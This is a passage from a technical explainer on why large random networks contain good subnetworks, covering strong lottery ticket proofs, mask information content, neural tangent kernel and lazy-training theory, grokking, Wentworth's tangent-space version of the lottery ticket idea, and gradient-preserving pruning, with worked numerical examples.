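Edge-popup also requires someone to decide in advance how many weights each layer keeps. Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, point out that even a network with 950 weights in three layers allows over 18 million ways to set these numbers. Their method adds one dummy score for every real one, and the two kinds compete for a fixed number of places. A layer keeps only the weights whose real scores win a place, so the number can vary. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes,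 this gave an untrained subnetwork with 82.7% accuracy that kept about 19% of the weights, compared with 77.7% for edge-popup, which kept 10%. When double-scoring also kept 10%, its accuracy was 78.0%, almost the same as edge-popup's, so the main benefit is less tuning.

### Why large random networks contain good subnetworks

Ramanujan and colleagues argued informally that good subnetworks must exist. If a subnetwork matches a given trained network with a tiny probability q, and there are S subnetworks, then the chance that none of them matches is roughly (1 − q)ˢ. Widening the network increases S so quickly that this chance approaches zero. The argument does not determine how wide the network has to be.

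Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave the first proof of the existence of strong lottery tickets to include a bound on the width. For any target network with l layers and bounded weights, a wide enough random network with 2l layers can, with high probability, be masked to leave a subnetwork (the strong lottery ticket) whose output is within ε of the target's on every input of norm at most 1.

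Their proof approximates each target weight with a single random value close to it. A number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 lands within 0.01 of a given target about one time in a hundred, so each weight needs about a hundred draws, and halving the error doubles that number. For a target network with l layers of d neurons and an allowed error of ε, the proof requires a random network whose width grows roughly as d⁵l²/ε². When d is 100, the d⁵ factor alone is ten billion.

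Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, noticed that a mask can keep several random values, which the network then adds together. Suppose the target weight is 0.22 and the random values are 0.62, −0.41, 0.13, −0.83 and 0.35. The closest single value is 0.13, which is off by 0.09. Keeping both 0.62 and −0.41 gives 0.21, which is off by 0.01.

Each extra value doubles the number of subsets. Ten random values give 1,024 subset sums, and twenty give 1,048,576. The range of the sums grows much more slowly than their number, so they become densely packed. Near the middle of the range, the typical gap between neighbouring sums is about 0.003 with ten values and a few millionths with twenty. Halving the error therefore takes a small, fixed number of extra values. George Lueker proved in 1998 that a constant times log(1/ε) random values are enough, with high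 probability, to approximate every target between −0.5 and 0.5 at once to within an error of ε.

To use this in a network, suppose the target multiplies an input x by w. The random network sends x through n intermediate neurons, and the path through neuron i multiplies it first by aᵢ and then by bᵢ. Leaving ReLU aside, a mask that keeps the set of paths S computes

(sum of aᵢbᵢ over the paths i in S) · x

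so the problem is to find a subset of the products aᵢbᵢ that adds up to nearly w. ReLU blocks negative values, so the proof uses one group of neurons for positive inputs and another for negative inputs. The intermediate neurons form an additional layer, which is why the random network has to be twice as deep as the target. Different target neurons in the same layer can share intermediate neurons, because the mask can choose a different subset of connections for each one.

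This reduces the required width to d · log(dl/ε), up to a constant factor. Pensia and colleagues also show that this width is close to the smallest possible for two-layer random networks. A network with N weights has only 2ᴺ masks, and each clearly different target needs its own mask. Specifying a layer of d × d weights to accuracy ε takes about d² · log₂(1/ε) bits, so the random network needs at least about that many weights.

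One experiment used subsets of random values to approximate the 397,000 weights of a trained MNIST classifier. For each weight, a standard optimisation program searched about 21 random values for the best subset. The chosen subsets contained 3.7 million values, about nine per weight. The copy matched the original's 97.19% accuracy, but the search took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. The experiment confirms that suitable subsets exist, but the method finds them by copying a network that gradient descent has already trained.

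### Attention layers and rounded weights

Later proofs extend the result to more realistic networks. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) covers attention, the part of a language model that compares different positions in a text. For each position, an attention layer computes a query vector and a key vector, and compares two positions by taking the inner product of one's query and the other's key. This multiplies the query weights by the key weights, so the two sets of random weights act like two consecutive layers that imitate one, and attention needs no additional layers. The proof also covers whole transformers, the architecture behind most language models, if they have no normalisation layers.

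In a small synthetic test, the error of the pruned attention layer fell exponentially as its query and key vectors grew, halving with about every 12 added dimensions. The proof assumes unusually large initial query and key weights, which also helped in practice. When Otsuka and colleagues used edge-popup to find subnetworks of random GPT-2 language models, multiplying these initial weights by about 2.8 gave subnetworks that predicted Wikipedia text better and came closer to trained models.

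Computers store weights with limited precision. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) proves a strong lottery ticket result for weights drawn from an evenly spaced grid. The result covers both exact and approximate copies of a target network. The basic subset-sum argument also doesn't control how many weights the mask keeps. *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Natale, Ferré and Giambartolomei, 2024) bounds that number by considering only subsets of a fixed size.

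### How much information a mask holds

These theorems appear to support the idea that training selects something already present. But a mask can carry a great deal of information. The number of ways to keep a share p of n weights is about 2 to the power n · H(p), where

H(p) = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.2, H(p) is 0.72, so keeping 20% of a million weights allows about 2^720,000 masks. Specifying one takes about 720,000 bits, or 90 kilobytes. For the Wide ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the same formula gives about 61 million bits, or almost three bits for each weight of the ResNet-34 whose accuracy it matched.

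Zhou and colleagues note that the whole network can be reconstructed from the mask and the random seed, the short number the program uses to generate the weights. The seed doesn't depend on the training data, so anything the network has learned about digits or photographs must be in the mask.

Choosing a good mask may use only part of this capacity. If one mask in 2ᵇ were good enough, finding one would take b bits of optimisation on Yudkowsky's measure, and b could be far below 720,000. But b can't be very small, because random masks perform at about chance. In Christopherson and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST experiments, random masks that kept 10% of the weights averaged 8.9% accuracy.

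Finding a good mask also takes a lot of computation. Ramanujan and colleagues ran edge-popup for 100 passes through the training data, and Christopherson and colleagues estimate that their method takes about as much computation as ordinary training. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the best mask for every possible dataset, because such an algorithm could also find the best small network. Finding that network is hard for ordinary training too, so choosing from existing weights is no easier than training them in the worst case.

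The theorems also can't explain why gradient descent finds good solutions, because they apply equally to bad ones. The guarantee of Pensia and colleagues covers every target network of a given size at once. A random network that contains a good digit classifier under one mask therefore also contains, under other masks, a classifier that gets every digit wrong and small networks with many other unwanted behaviours, possibly including deception.

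Wentworth illustrated this with an artificial network in which every pair of neurons has many connections, with weights spaced like powers of two. A mask can select weights that add up to any value, as binary digits do. It can therefore turn the network into any circuit with the same number of neurons, but Wentworth thought it wrong to say that the initial network contains anything useful. The random networks in the theorems differ mainly in having random weights instead of powers of two.

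### Present under a mask, active in the full network

Wentworth doubted that a network at initialisation contains a circuit for recognising dogs in the sense the popular picture requires, which is something like a neuron that already responds to dogs. He thought this plausible for very simple patterns such as edges, but there are far too many complex functions for a random network to have a neuron for each. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the number of subnetworks also grows extremely fast, so a network only slightly larger than a given circuit can contain it, as the subset-sum result shows.

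A strong lottery ticket recognises dogs only once the mask has disconnected its neurons from the rest of the network. Until then, none of those neurons responds to dogs in particular, so Wentworth objected that gradient descent has no reason to strengthen them for that task. In the nine-weight network, the best mask removes the input weight −0.3 from neuron 1, which changes the neuron's output from 0.7 to 1.0. The mask therefore changes what the neuron computes as well as selecting it.

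Malach and colleagues proved that, in networks with one hidden layer, pruning only whole hidden neurons is only as powerful as training the output weights on top of random, frozen neurons, because the remaining neurons compute exactly what they did before. Training only the output weights can require exponentially many neurons, or exponentially large weights, to imitate even a single ReLU neuron. Removing individual weights is far more powerful because it changes what the neurons compute.

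A commenter replied that gradient descent may still have a signal to follow. Each connection belongs to many subnetworks, some good and some bad, and its gradient roughly measures how much it contributes to the good ones compared with the bad. The earlier training step on the nine-weight network fits this reply. It increased the size of all five weights that the best mask keeps, and shrank the −0.3 weight and neuron 2's output weight, which the mask has to remove or cut off.

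In a deeper network, whether a connection helps depends on how later layers use its signal, and those layers are changing too. Gradients can still guide a search for a good mask, as edge-popup shows. But edge-popup calculates its gradients with the unselected weights switched off, while ordinary training leaves every weight connected, so its success doesn't show that ordinary training finds the same subnetworks.

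Masks taken from trained networks give the more direct test that Filan asked for. In the six-layer CIFAR-10 network of Zhou and colleagues, applying such a mask to the initial weights gave 24.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for a mask learned directly on the same kind of untrained network. Much better subnetworks therefore existed at initialisation than the one found through ordinary training, at least when the mask is derived this way.

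The gap was smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where Christopherson and colleagues used masks from iterative magnitude pruning. With 10% of the weights kept, untrained networks with these masks reached 64.2% accuracy, against 77.7% with edge-popup. With 5% kept, they did about as well as edge-popup, reaching 62.1% against edge-popup's 60.6%. Masks found through training therefore contain useful information about the initial weights, especially on easier tasks. But because iterative pruning takes several runs, we can't infer from these masks what a single ordinary run selects.

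Even when a mask finds something useful at initialisation, later training can change it substantially. In Bebchuk and Shavit's toy model, training the 25% of weights that a mask kept raised accuracy from 85.6% to 96.3%. The network added many new codes (patterns of weights that detect particular combinations of inputs), and one code moved to a different neuron. Bebchuk and Shavit describe the initial state as a basin from which training could reach many different combinations of codes.

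## Training that stays close to the starting weights

A mask keeps each surviving weight at its exact starting value. Ordinary training moves all the weights, but in a very wide network each one may move so little that the starting weights still almost entirely determine the result. A formula can then predict the trained network without any training. The formula relies mainly on the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named and analysed in *Neural Tangent Kernel*.

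### From slopes to a kernel

Write Δ for the change in the weights since initialisation, and ∇f(x, θ₀) for the slopes of the output at input x, one for each weight. For small Δ, the first-order approximation introduced earlier is

f(x, θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · Δ

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The right-hand side defines the linearised network. Its output is a straight-line function of the weights but can still be a complicated function of x, because the slopes depend on x in a complicated way.

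A gradient step on a training example x′ moves the weights along ∇f(x′, θ₀). By the formula above, this changes the output at any other input x in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x, θ₀) · ∇f(x′, θ₀)

The neural tangent kernel is large for two inputs when changing the same weights moves both outputs in the same direction, so that learning about one input also changes the prediction for the other. For n training examples, the values for all pairs form an n × n matrix, K.

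In the nine-weight network, K is 3.19 for the training input (2, 1) paired with itself, and 1.76 for (2, 1) paired with a new input, (1, 2). The earlier training step changed each weight by 0.14 times its slope, so the linearised network predicts that the output for (2, 1) rises by 0.14 × 3.19 = 0.45 and the output for (1, 2) rises by 0.14 × 1.76 = 0.25, from −0.35 to −0.10. The real network's output for (1, 2) after the step is −0.04. Nearly all of the difference comes from neuron 1, which was inactive on (1, 2) before the step and became active after it.

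### How the errors shrink

Let eᵢ be the output on training example i minus its target, and take half the sum of the squared errors as the loss. (The half only removes a factor of 2.) Gradient flow replaces separate steps with continuous motion down the slope:

dΔ/dt = −(e₁∇f(x₁) + e₂∇f(x₂) + … + eₙ∇f(xₙ))

Taking the inner product of both sides with ∇f(xᵢ) gives the rate at which error i changes. For all the errors together, this is

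de/dt = −K e

The equation holds exactly for any network, provided that K is recalculated from the current weights at every moment. In the linearised network the slopes never change, so K is constant and the equation has a simple solution:

e(t) = exp(−Kt) e(0)

The exponential of a matrix is easiest to understand through the matrix's eigenvectors, the directions that it stretches without turning. Each eigenvector has its own stretching factor, the eigenvalue λ. The part of the error along that eigenvector shrinks as exp(−λt), independently of the other parts.

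Suppose there are two training examples and K = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. This matrix multiplies the vector (1, 1) by 3 and (1, −1) by 1. The first vector represents equal errors on both examples, and the second represents opposite errors. After one unit of time, the equal part shrinks to exp(−3), about 5% of its starting size, and the opposite part to exp(−1), about 37%.

The two examples also affect each other during training. If the first output starts 1 too low and the second starts correct, then after one unit of time the first is 0.21 too low and the second is 0.16 too high. Raising the first output also raised the second, and training corrects this only later.

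Jacot and colleagues saw this as a reason to stop training early, since the network fits patterns with large eigenvalues first. Eigenvalues also motivate one method of pruning before training. *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow* (Wang, Zhang and Grosse, 2020) removes the weights that contribute least to the size of the overall gradient. This tends to keep the kernel large in the directions where the errors lie, so the pruned network should learn quickly, though fast fitting doesn't guarantee good predictions on new data. Removing 80% of the weights of a VGG-16 with this method lowered its accuracy on ImageNet by 1.6 points.

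### The smallest change that fits

Infinitely many weight settings let an overparameterised linearised network fit its training data. Gradient flow always ends at the one closest to the starting weights, measured by the sum of squared changes.

The proof starts from the fact that training only adds multiples of the slope lists ∇f(x₁), …, ∇f(xₙ), so the total change Δ is a combination of them. Any other change that fits the data must equal Δ + d, where d has no effect on any training output. So d is at right angles to every slope list, and therefore to Δ. By Pythagoras, the squared length of Δ + d is the sum of the squared lengths of Δ and d, so Δ + d is longer than Δ unless d is zero.

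A model with three weights gives the kernel in the example above if its slopes are (1, 1, 0) for the first training input and (0, 1, 1) for the second. To raise the first output by 1 and leave the second unchanged, the changes to the first two weights must add up to 1 and the changes to the last two must cancel. The table compares three solutions by their effect on a new input with slopes (1, 0, 1).

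| Changes in the three weights | Sum of squares | Change in output on the new input |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3, 1/3, −1/3 | 0.67 | +0.33 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 0, 1, −1 | 2 | −1 |

All three fit the training data equally well but disagree about the new input. Gradient flow gives the first. If K has no zero eigenvalues, the general solution is

Δ = c₁∇f(x₁) + … + cₙ∇f(xₙ), with c = −K⁻¹ e(0)

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gives similar formulas for the weights and outputs at every moment of training, and these formulas depend only on the data and the initial network. In this sense, training selects a function from the tangent space.

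### Why wide networks barely move

These formulas would be of little use if real networks quickly left the region where the straight-line approximation holds. Very wide ones need not. Take a network with one hidden layer of m neurons:

f(x) = (1/√m) × (v₁φ(w₁ · x) + … + vₘφ(wₘ · x))

Here φ is the activation function, such as ReLU, and the weights start as independent random numbers of order one. The m terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows only as √m. Dividing by √m keeps the initial output at about the same size for every width.

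Each slope also contains the factor 1/√m, so each weight moves by about 1/√m during training. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, so the effects on the output add up. Each movement changes the output by about 1/√m × 1/√m = 1/m, and together the m neurons change it by an amount of order one. With 10,000 hidden neurons, a typical weight moves by about 0.01 while the output moves by about 1.

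The kernel is a sum of m terms, each of size about 1/m, so it behaves like an average over neurons. When m is large, this average is nearly the same for every random initialisation. During training, each term changes by a proportion of at most about 1/√m, so the average hardly changes.

Jacot and colleagues proved both facts for fully connected networks of any depth. As the layers become infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the type of neuron and the scale of the initial weights, and it stays constant during training. Two very wide networks with different random weights therefore have practically the same kernel, which leaves little room for a lucky draw of initial weights, although each network still starts from its own random function. The hidden layers still take part in learning, because the vanishingly small changes in their neurons'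 values have a substantial combined effect.

Lee and colleagues proved that, for squared loss, the gap between a real network's outputs and those of its linearised version shrinks as 1/√width throughout training, if the step size is below a threshold set by the kernel's eigenvalues. They also measured how far the weights moved in networks with three hidden layers trained on 128 MNIST images. The relative change fell roughly as 1/√width in the first and last layers. It fell as 1/width in the middle layers, where the change is spread over far more weights.

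In their largest test, they trained a wide residual network with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using squared loss. The network closely followed its linearised version. Across their experiments, the match improved with width and worsened with more training data. It was also less reliable with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which drives outputs to keep growing. If the network and its linearised version had already diverged when this growth began, the gap widened much more.

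Lee and colleagues also compared gradient descent with Bayesian inference, here equivalent to guess and check. The comparison can be exact at infinite width, because the outputs of random networks then follow a Gaussian distribution. Training only the last layer gives the same distribution of predictions as guess and check. Training all the layers generally gives a different distribution, which isn't the posterior of any probabilistic model. In an experiment with 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, the two distributions were similar but noticeably different. So even when training selects from the tangent space, it may not be equivalent to random sampling.

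### Output scale decides the regime

Widening the network is only one way to keep the slopes constant. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that almost any model behaves like its linearised version if its output is multiplied by a large enough number and starts near zero. They call this lazy training.

A model with one weight shows why. Its output is w² − 1, and w starts at 1, so the initial output is 0. If the target is 1, w has to rise to 1.41, which increases the slope of the output from 2 to 2.83, or by 41%. If the output is multiplied by 100, w only has to rise to about 1.005 to reach the same target. The slope then changes by only 0.5%, so the model is lazy despite having only one weight.

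For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues derived a general criterion. Training is lazy when

κ = (initial distance from the target) × (curvature) / (slope)²

is much smaller than 1, where slope and curvature describe how the output responds to the weights. In the one-weight model, κ is 0.5 without the multiplier and 0.005 with it. Multiplying the output by α multiplies the curvature by α but the squared slope by α², so κ falls as 1/α as long as the initial distance stays about the same.

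For a network with one hidden layer of m neurons and an output multiplier α(m), their bound on κ is roughly

1/√m + 1/(m × α(m))

With the usual multiplier of 1/√m, both terms shrink as the network widens, and training becomes lazy. With a multiplier of 1/m, known as mean-field scaling, the second term stays at 1, and the neurons keep moving at any width. Large initial weights also make training lazy if the initial output stays bounded, while small ones allow initially weak features to grow.

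Chizat and colleagues tested how well lazy networks generalise by training a network with 50 hidden neurons to imitate one with three, using 1,000 examples with 100 input values each. Test error rose with the scale of the initial weights until it levelled off at the error of the linearised network. They also plotted the neurons' paths in a version with two input values. The neurons turned to match the three they were imitating when the initial weights were small, but hardly moved when the initial weights were large, although the network still fitted its training data.

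### Infinitely wide networks that learn features

Given how much the multiplier matters, an infinitely wide network doesn't have to be in the kernel regime. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) classifies the ways to scale a deep fully connected network with its width, n. Each way specifies how the multiplier on each layer's weights, the size of that layer's initial random numbers, and the step size of the whole network depend on n. The paper excludes choices that make the network's values blow up as n grows, and choices under which its output never changes.

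For smooth types of neuron, they proved that every remaining choice leads to exactly one of two limits. Either the last hidden layer's response to an input changes substantially, or the outputs follow a fixed kernel.

The difference arises within a single gradient step, where the error signal reaches a hidden neuron through its output weight. Under the kernel scaling, this weight has size 1/√n, so the step changes the neuron's value by about 1/√n, which vanishes as n grows. Under the mean-field scaling, the output weight is even smaller, at 1/n, but the scaling multiplies the update to the neuron's input weights by n, so the neuron's value changes by an amount of order one.

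| Scaling | Change in a hidden neuron's value | Infinite-width limit |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel scaling of Jacot and colleagues | about 1/√n | fixed kernel |
| Standard scaling, step size proportional to 1/n | about 1/√n | fixed kernel |
| Mean-field scaling, one hidden layer | order one | feature learning |
| Maximal update scaling | order one | feature learning |

The standard scaling, the default in common software, is stable only if the step size shrinks as 1/n, which leads to the kernel limit. Standard networks of ordinary width can still learn features, because the theorem concerns only the limit. Yang and Hu designed the maximal update scaling so that every layer changes as much as stability allows. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) describes another scaling with a feature-learning limit, in which signals beyond the first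 layer vanish at initialisation but every layer learns features after the first gradient step.

The kernel limit has a serious flaw as a model of modern practice: it doesn't capture the benefit of pretraining a network on one task and then adapting it to another. Yang and Hu proved that in this limit, a pretrained network whose last layer is replaced does no better on the new task than one with random weights, even if all its layers are then trained. This is because pretraining leaves the hidden features essentially unchanged.

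They checked this with Word2Vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it. The numbers for American cities and states formed separate groups in the feature-learning limit but looked essentially random in the kernel limit. As finite networks with the maximal update scaling grew wider, they came closer to the feature-learning limit rather than the kernel limit.

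### The accuracy gap

If ordinary training only selected from the initial tangent space, a linearised network should do about as well on new data as the real one. Chizat and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with two widened image classifiers. They multiplied the outputs by ten million to force lazy training, and confirmed that nearly every neuron responded to the same images at the end as at the start. The table also includes two methods that learn only how to combine fixed features.

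| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Hand-designed features | not given | 82.3% |
| Random features | not given | 84.2% |
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |

The gaps of 28 and 34 points probably exaggerate the kernel's weakness. The linearised networks got only 55% to 61% of their training images right, although they had more than enough weights to fit them all. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning some eigenvalues are so much smaller than others that the corresponding errors barely shrink in any realistic training time. They cite another group's linearised network, designed to avoid this problem, which reached 77.4%. Part of the gap therefore comes from slow fitting, but that network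 still trails both the ordinarily trained networks and the fixed-feature methods.

Lee and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10 that a very wide network can closely follow its linearised version, under a suitable scaling and with small steps. This is consistent with the view of Chizat and colleagues, who accept that wide networks can be lazy but argue that the ones that perform well are far from that limit.

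### When the kernel changes

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the kernel while image classifiers trained normally. To compare the kernel at two moments, they flattened each kernel matrix into a vector and measured the angle between the two vectors. This measure ignores changes in overall size, so a kernel whose entries all double counts as unchanged.

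In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the kernel changed rapidly during the first two or three passes through the training data, then kept changing at a slow, steady rate. A run with a constant step size showed the same pattern, so the slowdown isn't just a result of the usual reduction in step size late in training. Other image classifiers behaved similarly.

To find out when the kernel becomes useful, the researchers trained the full network for some time, linearised it at its current weights, and continued training only the linearised version. Linearising after three or four passes gave at most a third of the test error of linearising at initialisation. Linearising after 30 to 90 of the 200 passes gave about the same error as training the full network to the end.

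Large steps might have caused the early mismatch, since the kernel theory assumes very small ones, so Fort and colleagues also continued training the full network with very small steps. It still beat its linearised version when the switch came in the first few passes through the data, but not when it came later. The advantage disappeared at about the same time as the error barrier between copies of the network. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the random starting weights leave important aspects of the final network undetermined, and that early training determines many of them while it changes the kernel.

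The linear approximation may therefore describe the later part of training quite well, but with a kernel learned earlier in training. The functions available at that point differ from those available at initialisation.

Pretraining greatly helps large language models with later tasks, so Yang and Hu's theorem suggests that the kernel limit can't describe pretraining well. Fine-tuning is different because it starts from weights that already encode learned features. It could stay close to those weights and select from the tangent space that pretraining produced.

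The earlier experiments on Qwen2.5, where training a random 1% of the weights was enough, are compatible with this but don't establish it. A change to only a few weights can still be large, and even a small change can alter the slopes considerably. A direct test would be to linearise the model at its pretrained weights and compare the linearised model's answers with those of the fine-tuned model.

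### Grokking as a late departure

Some small networks stay near the kernel regime for a long time and then leave it. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only much later. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that such a network first finds roughly the solution its initial kernel would give, which fits the training data but generalises badly, and that slower changes in the features then lead to a better solution.

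One study examined a network with one hidden layer trained to learn the square of a single weighted sum of its D inputs. The network's initial kernel has an eigenvalue of 1/D for linear functions but only 2ε/D² for quadratic ones, where ε controls the strength of each neuron's quadratic response. Learning the target with this fixed kernel takes about D²/(2ε) examples, whereas a network whose neurons can align their weights with the target's needs only on the order of D. If D is 100 and ε is 0.5, the kernel needs about 10,000 examples and the feature-learning network roughly 100.

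With a training set between these sizes, only feature learning, not lazy training, can generalise. Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay between fitting and generalising with an output multiplier, as in the lazy training experiments. Increasing the multiplier lengthened the delay. Small values removed it, and in the limit of very large values the network never generalised well.

The target must also suit the initial kernel badly. Kumar and colleagues measure the match by

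alignment = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ × ‖y‖²)

where y lists the targets and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. For the matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the alignment is 0.95 when the targets are (1, 1), the direction that training fits fastest, and 0.32 when they are (1, −1). Grokking requires low alignment, a start in the lazy regime, and a training set that is large enough to allow generalisation but too small to make it immediate.

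Earlier explanations of grokking held that weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, gradually replaces a memorised solution with one that needs smaller weights. Kumar and colleagues produced grokking without weight decay, both on their squared target and on modular arithmetic (the clock-style addition described earlier), and the overall size of the weights grew during training. They argue that large initial weights had seemed important because such weights make training lazy. Changing the output multiplier alone eliminated grokking in a small transformer that another group had used to study modular addition.

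*Do Mice Grok?* (2024) cites several later studies in support of this account, but the role of weight size remains open. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), the two often go together, but it is still unclear which causes the other.

Weight decay may also drive grokking in some networks, even if grokking doesn't require it in general. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, describe three stages in a small network trained with weight decay. The network first memorises its training examples, using features that are partly correct. In the two later stages, weight decay removes noise and refines the features until the network can add pairs of numbers it didn't see in training.

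## Lottery tickets redefined with the neural tangent kernel

In 2021, Wentworth redefined the lottery ticket using the finding that a wide network's parameters barely move during training. In his version, the tickets are the functions in the tangent space at initialisation. Training has to find one that gives the right output for every training example, and an overparameterised network usually has many. Wentworth wrote that SGD effectively picks one of these at random, a claim he credited to experiments by Mingard and colleagues.

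He wanted to keep the simplicity of the popular picture but drop its least plausible part, the idea that a random network already contains a circuit for recognising dogs. A function in the tangent space can combine millions of small weight changes, none of which has anything to do with dogs by itself. He was tentative about the proposal and said he wouldn't bet on it against someone likely to understand the subject.

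### What a ticket now is

Wentworth's post called the new tickets "subcircuits of the parameter tangent space". *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* asked whether this meant subnetworks, points in the tangent space, or pairs of one of each. Wentworth replied that each possible change of the weights, Δθ, gives one ticket, and that subnetworks hardly matter any more.

Another participant had asked Wentworth why a useful pattern must already exist in a single neuron, arguing that if a weighted sum of neurons recognised dogs, gradient descent could easily find it. Wentworth agreed that the tangent space was a better criterion for which patterns count as already present, but pointed out that it includes changes to the weights in every layer. In the nine-weight network, changing only the output weights gives combinations of three fixed functions, the values of the three neurons. The tangent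 space adds six more functions, one for each input weight. For example, neuron 1's first input weight adds a function equal to 0.4x₁ where that neuron is active and zero elsewhere.

Masks fit badly into this set because setting a weight to zero can be a large change. For example, setting all nine weights to zero makes the real network output 0, while the straight-line formula predicts −0.30. A heavily pruned network therefore has its own tangent space, which may differ greatly from the full network's.

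### Solving the linearised problem directly

One commenter suggested testing whether training selects from the tangent space by finding the best function there directly and comparing it with an ordinarily trained network. For squared loss, this only requires solving one large set of linear equations, plus some rule for choosing among the many solutions. If training does select from the tangent space, the two should perform about equally well. Wentworth believed existing results amounted to this test, but said he hadn't read enough to be sure.

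The lazy training experiments of Chizat and colleagues come close to it. Their linearised image classifiers did far worse than the ordinary ones, and slow fitting explains only part of the gap. So the answer appears to be no for standard image classifiers.

The error barriers between copies of ResNet-20 also suggest that the network does not behave like a linearised one. On the straight line between the weights of two copies of a linearised network, every output is a weighted average of the two copies' outputs. If both copies give the correct class the highest score, so does every network on the line. Two copies that each misclassify 8% of the test images therefore limit the error on the line to 16%. Frankle and colleagues measured an error of about 90% between copies of ResNet-20.

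Experiments by Fort and colleagues showed that Wentworth's account works better with the tangent space a few epochs into training, but then the random initialization alone no longer determines the options available to training.

### No random choice after initialisation

Where the linear approximation does hold, the claim that SGD picks a fitting function at random is wrong. Gradient flow reaches the solution with the smallest change in the weights, and its prediction for a new input x is

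f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x) · K⁻¹(y − f₀)

Here f₀(x) is the initial output for x, k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each training example, and y − f₀ is the vector of targets minus initial outputs. The starting weights and the data determine every term. The random order of the examples in SGD doesn't change the result if training reaches an exact fit, because each step adds multiples of the training examples' output gradients to the weights, and only one combination of those gradients fits the data (as long as K has no zero eigenvalues).

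In the earlier model with three weights, gradient flow always raises the output on the new input by 0.33. If we instead chose at random, drawing the three weight changes from a standard normal distribution and keeping only draws that fit the training data, the rise would still average 0.33 but would have a standard deviation of about 1.15.

Different random initializations of a very wide network have almost the same kernel, so they differ mainly in their initial function f₀. If researchers remove f₀, for example by subtracting the untrained network's output, training produces practically the same function from every initialization.

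### Reweighting every feature

Training in the kernel regime also doesn't select one good feature and discard the others. Each weight contributes a fixed feature to the linearised network, which is the slope of the output with respect to that weight, as a function of the input. In the smallest-change solution, each weight moves in proportion to the dot product of its feature's values on the training examples with the coefficients c = K⁻¹(y − f₀), where y − f₀ is the network's initial error on those examples. With one training example, a weight whose slope is three times another's moves three times as far and contributes nine times as much to the change in output. That ratio stays the same throughout training, so the stronger feature never replaces the weaker one.

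When several features are available, the smallest-change rule tends to spread the change across them. In the three-weight model, changing the first weight alone would fit both training examples, but gradient flow changes all three. If a thousand weights had identical slopes, each would contribute a thousandth of the required change.

Wentworth placed his proposal in the same family as Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction whose candidates are all possible computer programs. Solomonoff induction chooses among complete candidates by raising the weight of programs that predict the data perfectly and lowering the weight of the rest. Kernel training instead adds up features, few of which would be useful alone. Any part of the initial function that the training data don't affect also remains in the trained network instead of being suppressed.

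The options are still fixed at the start, as in the original lottery picture, so the network can't develop new features. But if K has no zero eigenvalues, the tangent space contains an exact fit for every possible set of training targets, including random ones. As with masks, the presence of a good function among the tickets therefore explains little. The explanation has to come from the kernel, which determines which of the functions that fit the training data is reached by training.

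### Pruning to preserve the gradient

Subnetworks drop out of Wentworth's version, but engineers have used the same kernel to choose them before training.

An early method of this kind, SNIP, gives each weight θ the score |θ · ∂L/∂θ|, which estimates how much the loss would change without it, and prunes the lowest scores. Wang and colleagues objected that an untrained network's loss is no better than chance, so there is little reason to preserve it. They also found that SNIP, when removing 99% of the weights, could nearly empty a whole layer and block the signal. Their alternative, GraSP, is the gradient-preserving method mentioned earlier. Write g for the gradient and H for the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how each slope changes as the other weights change. The score of a weight is

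score = −θ · (Hg)

A positive score means that removing the weight should lengthen the gradient, and GraSP prunes the weights with the highest scores. The link to the kernel is

g · g = rᵀKr = λ₁(u₁ · r)² + … + λₙ(uₙ · r)²

where r lists how fast the loss changes with each output, and uᵢ and λᵢ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of K. A long gradient therefore means large eigenvalues in the directions where the network still has errors to correct.

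But the gradient can also be long simply because the errors are large. The nine-weight network has this problem:

| Output weight removed | Output (target 1) | Squared length of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.30 | 6.25 |
| v₁ = 0.4 | 0.02 | 7.30 |
| v₂ = −0.5 | 0.40 | 2.74 |
| v₃ = 0.3 | 0.18 | 6.94 |

The plain criterion would prune v₁ first, although v₁ is the most useful of these three weights. Wang and colleagues recognised this risk and reduced it by smoothing the network's predictions before computing the scores.

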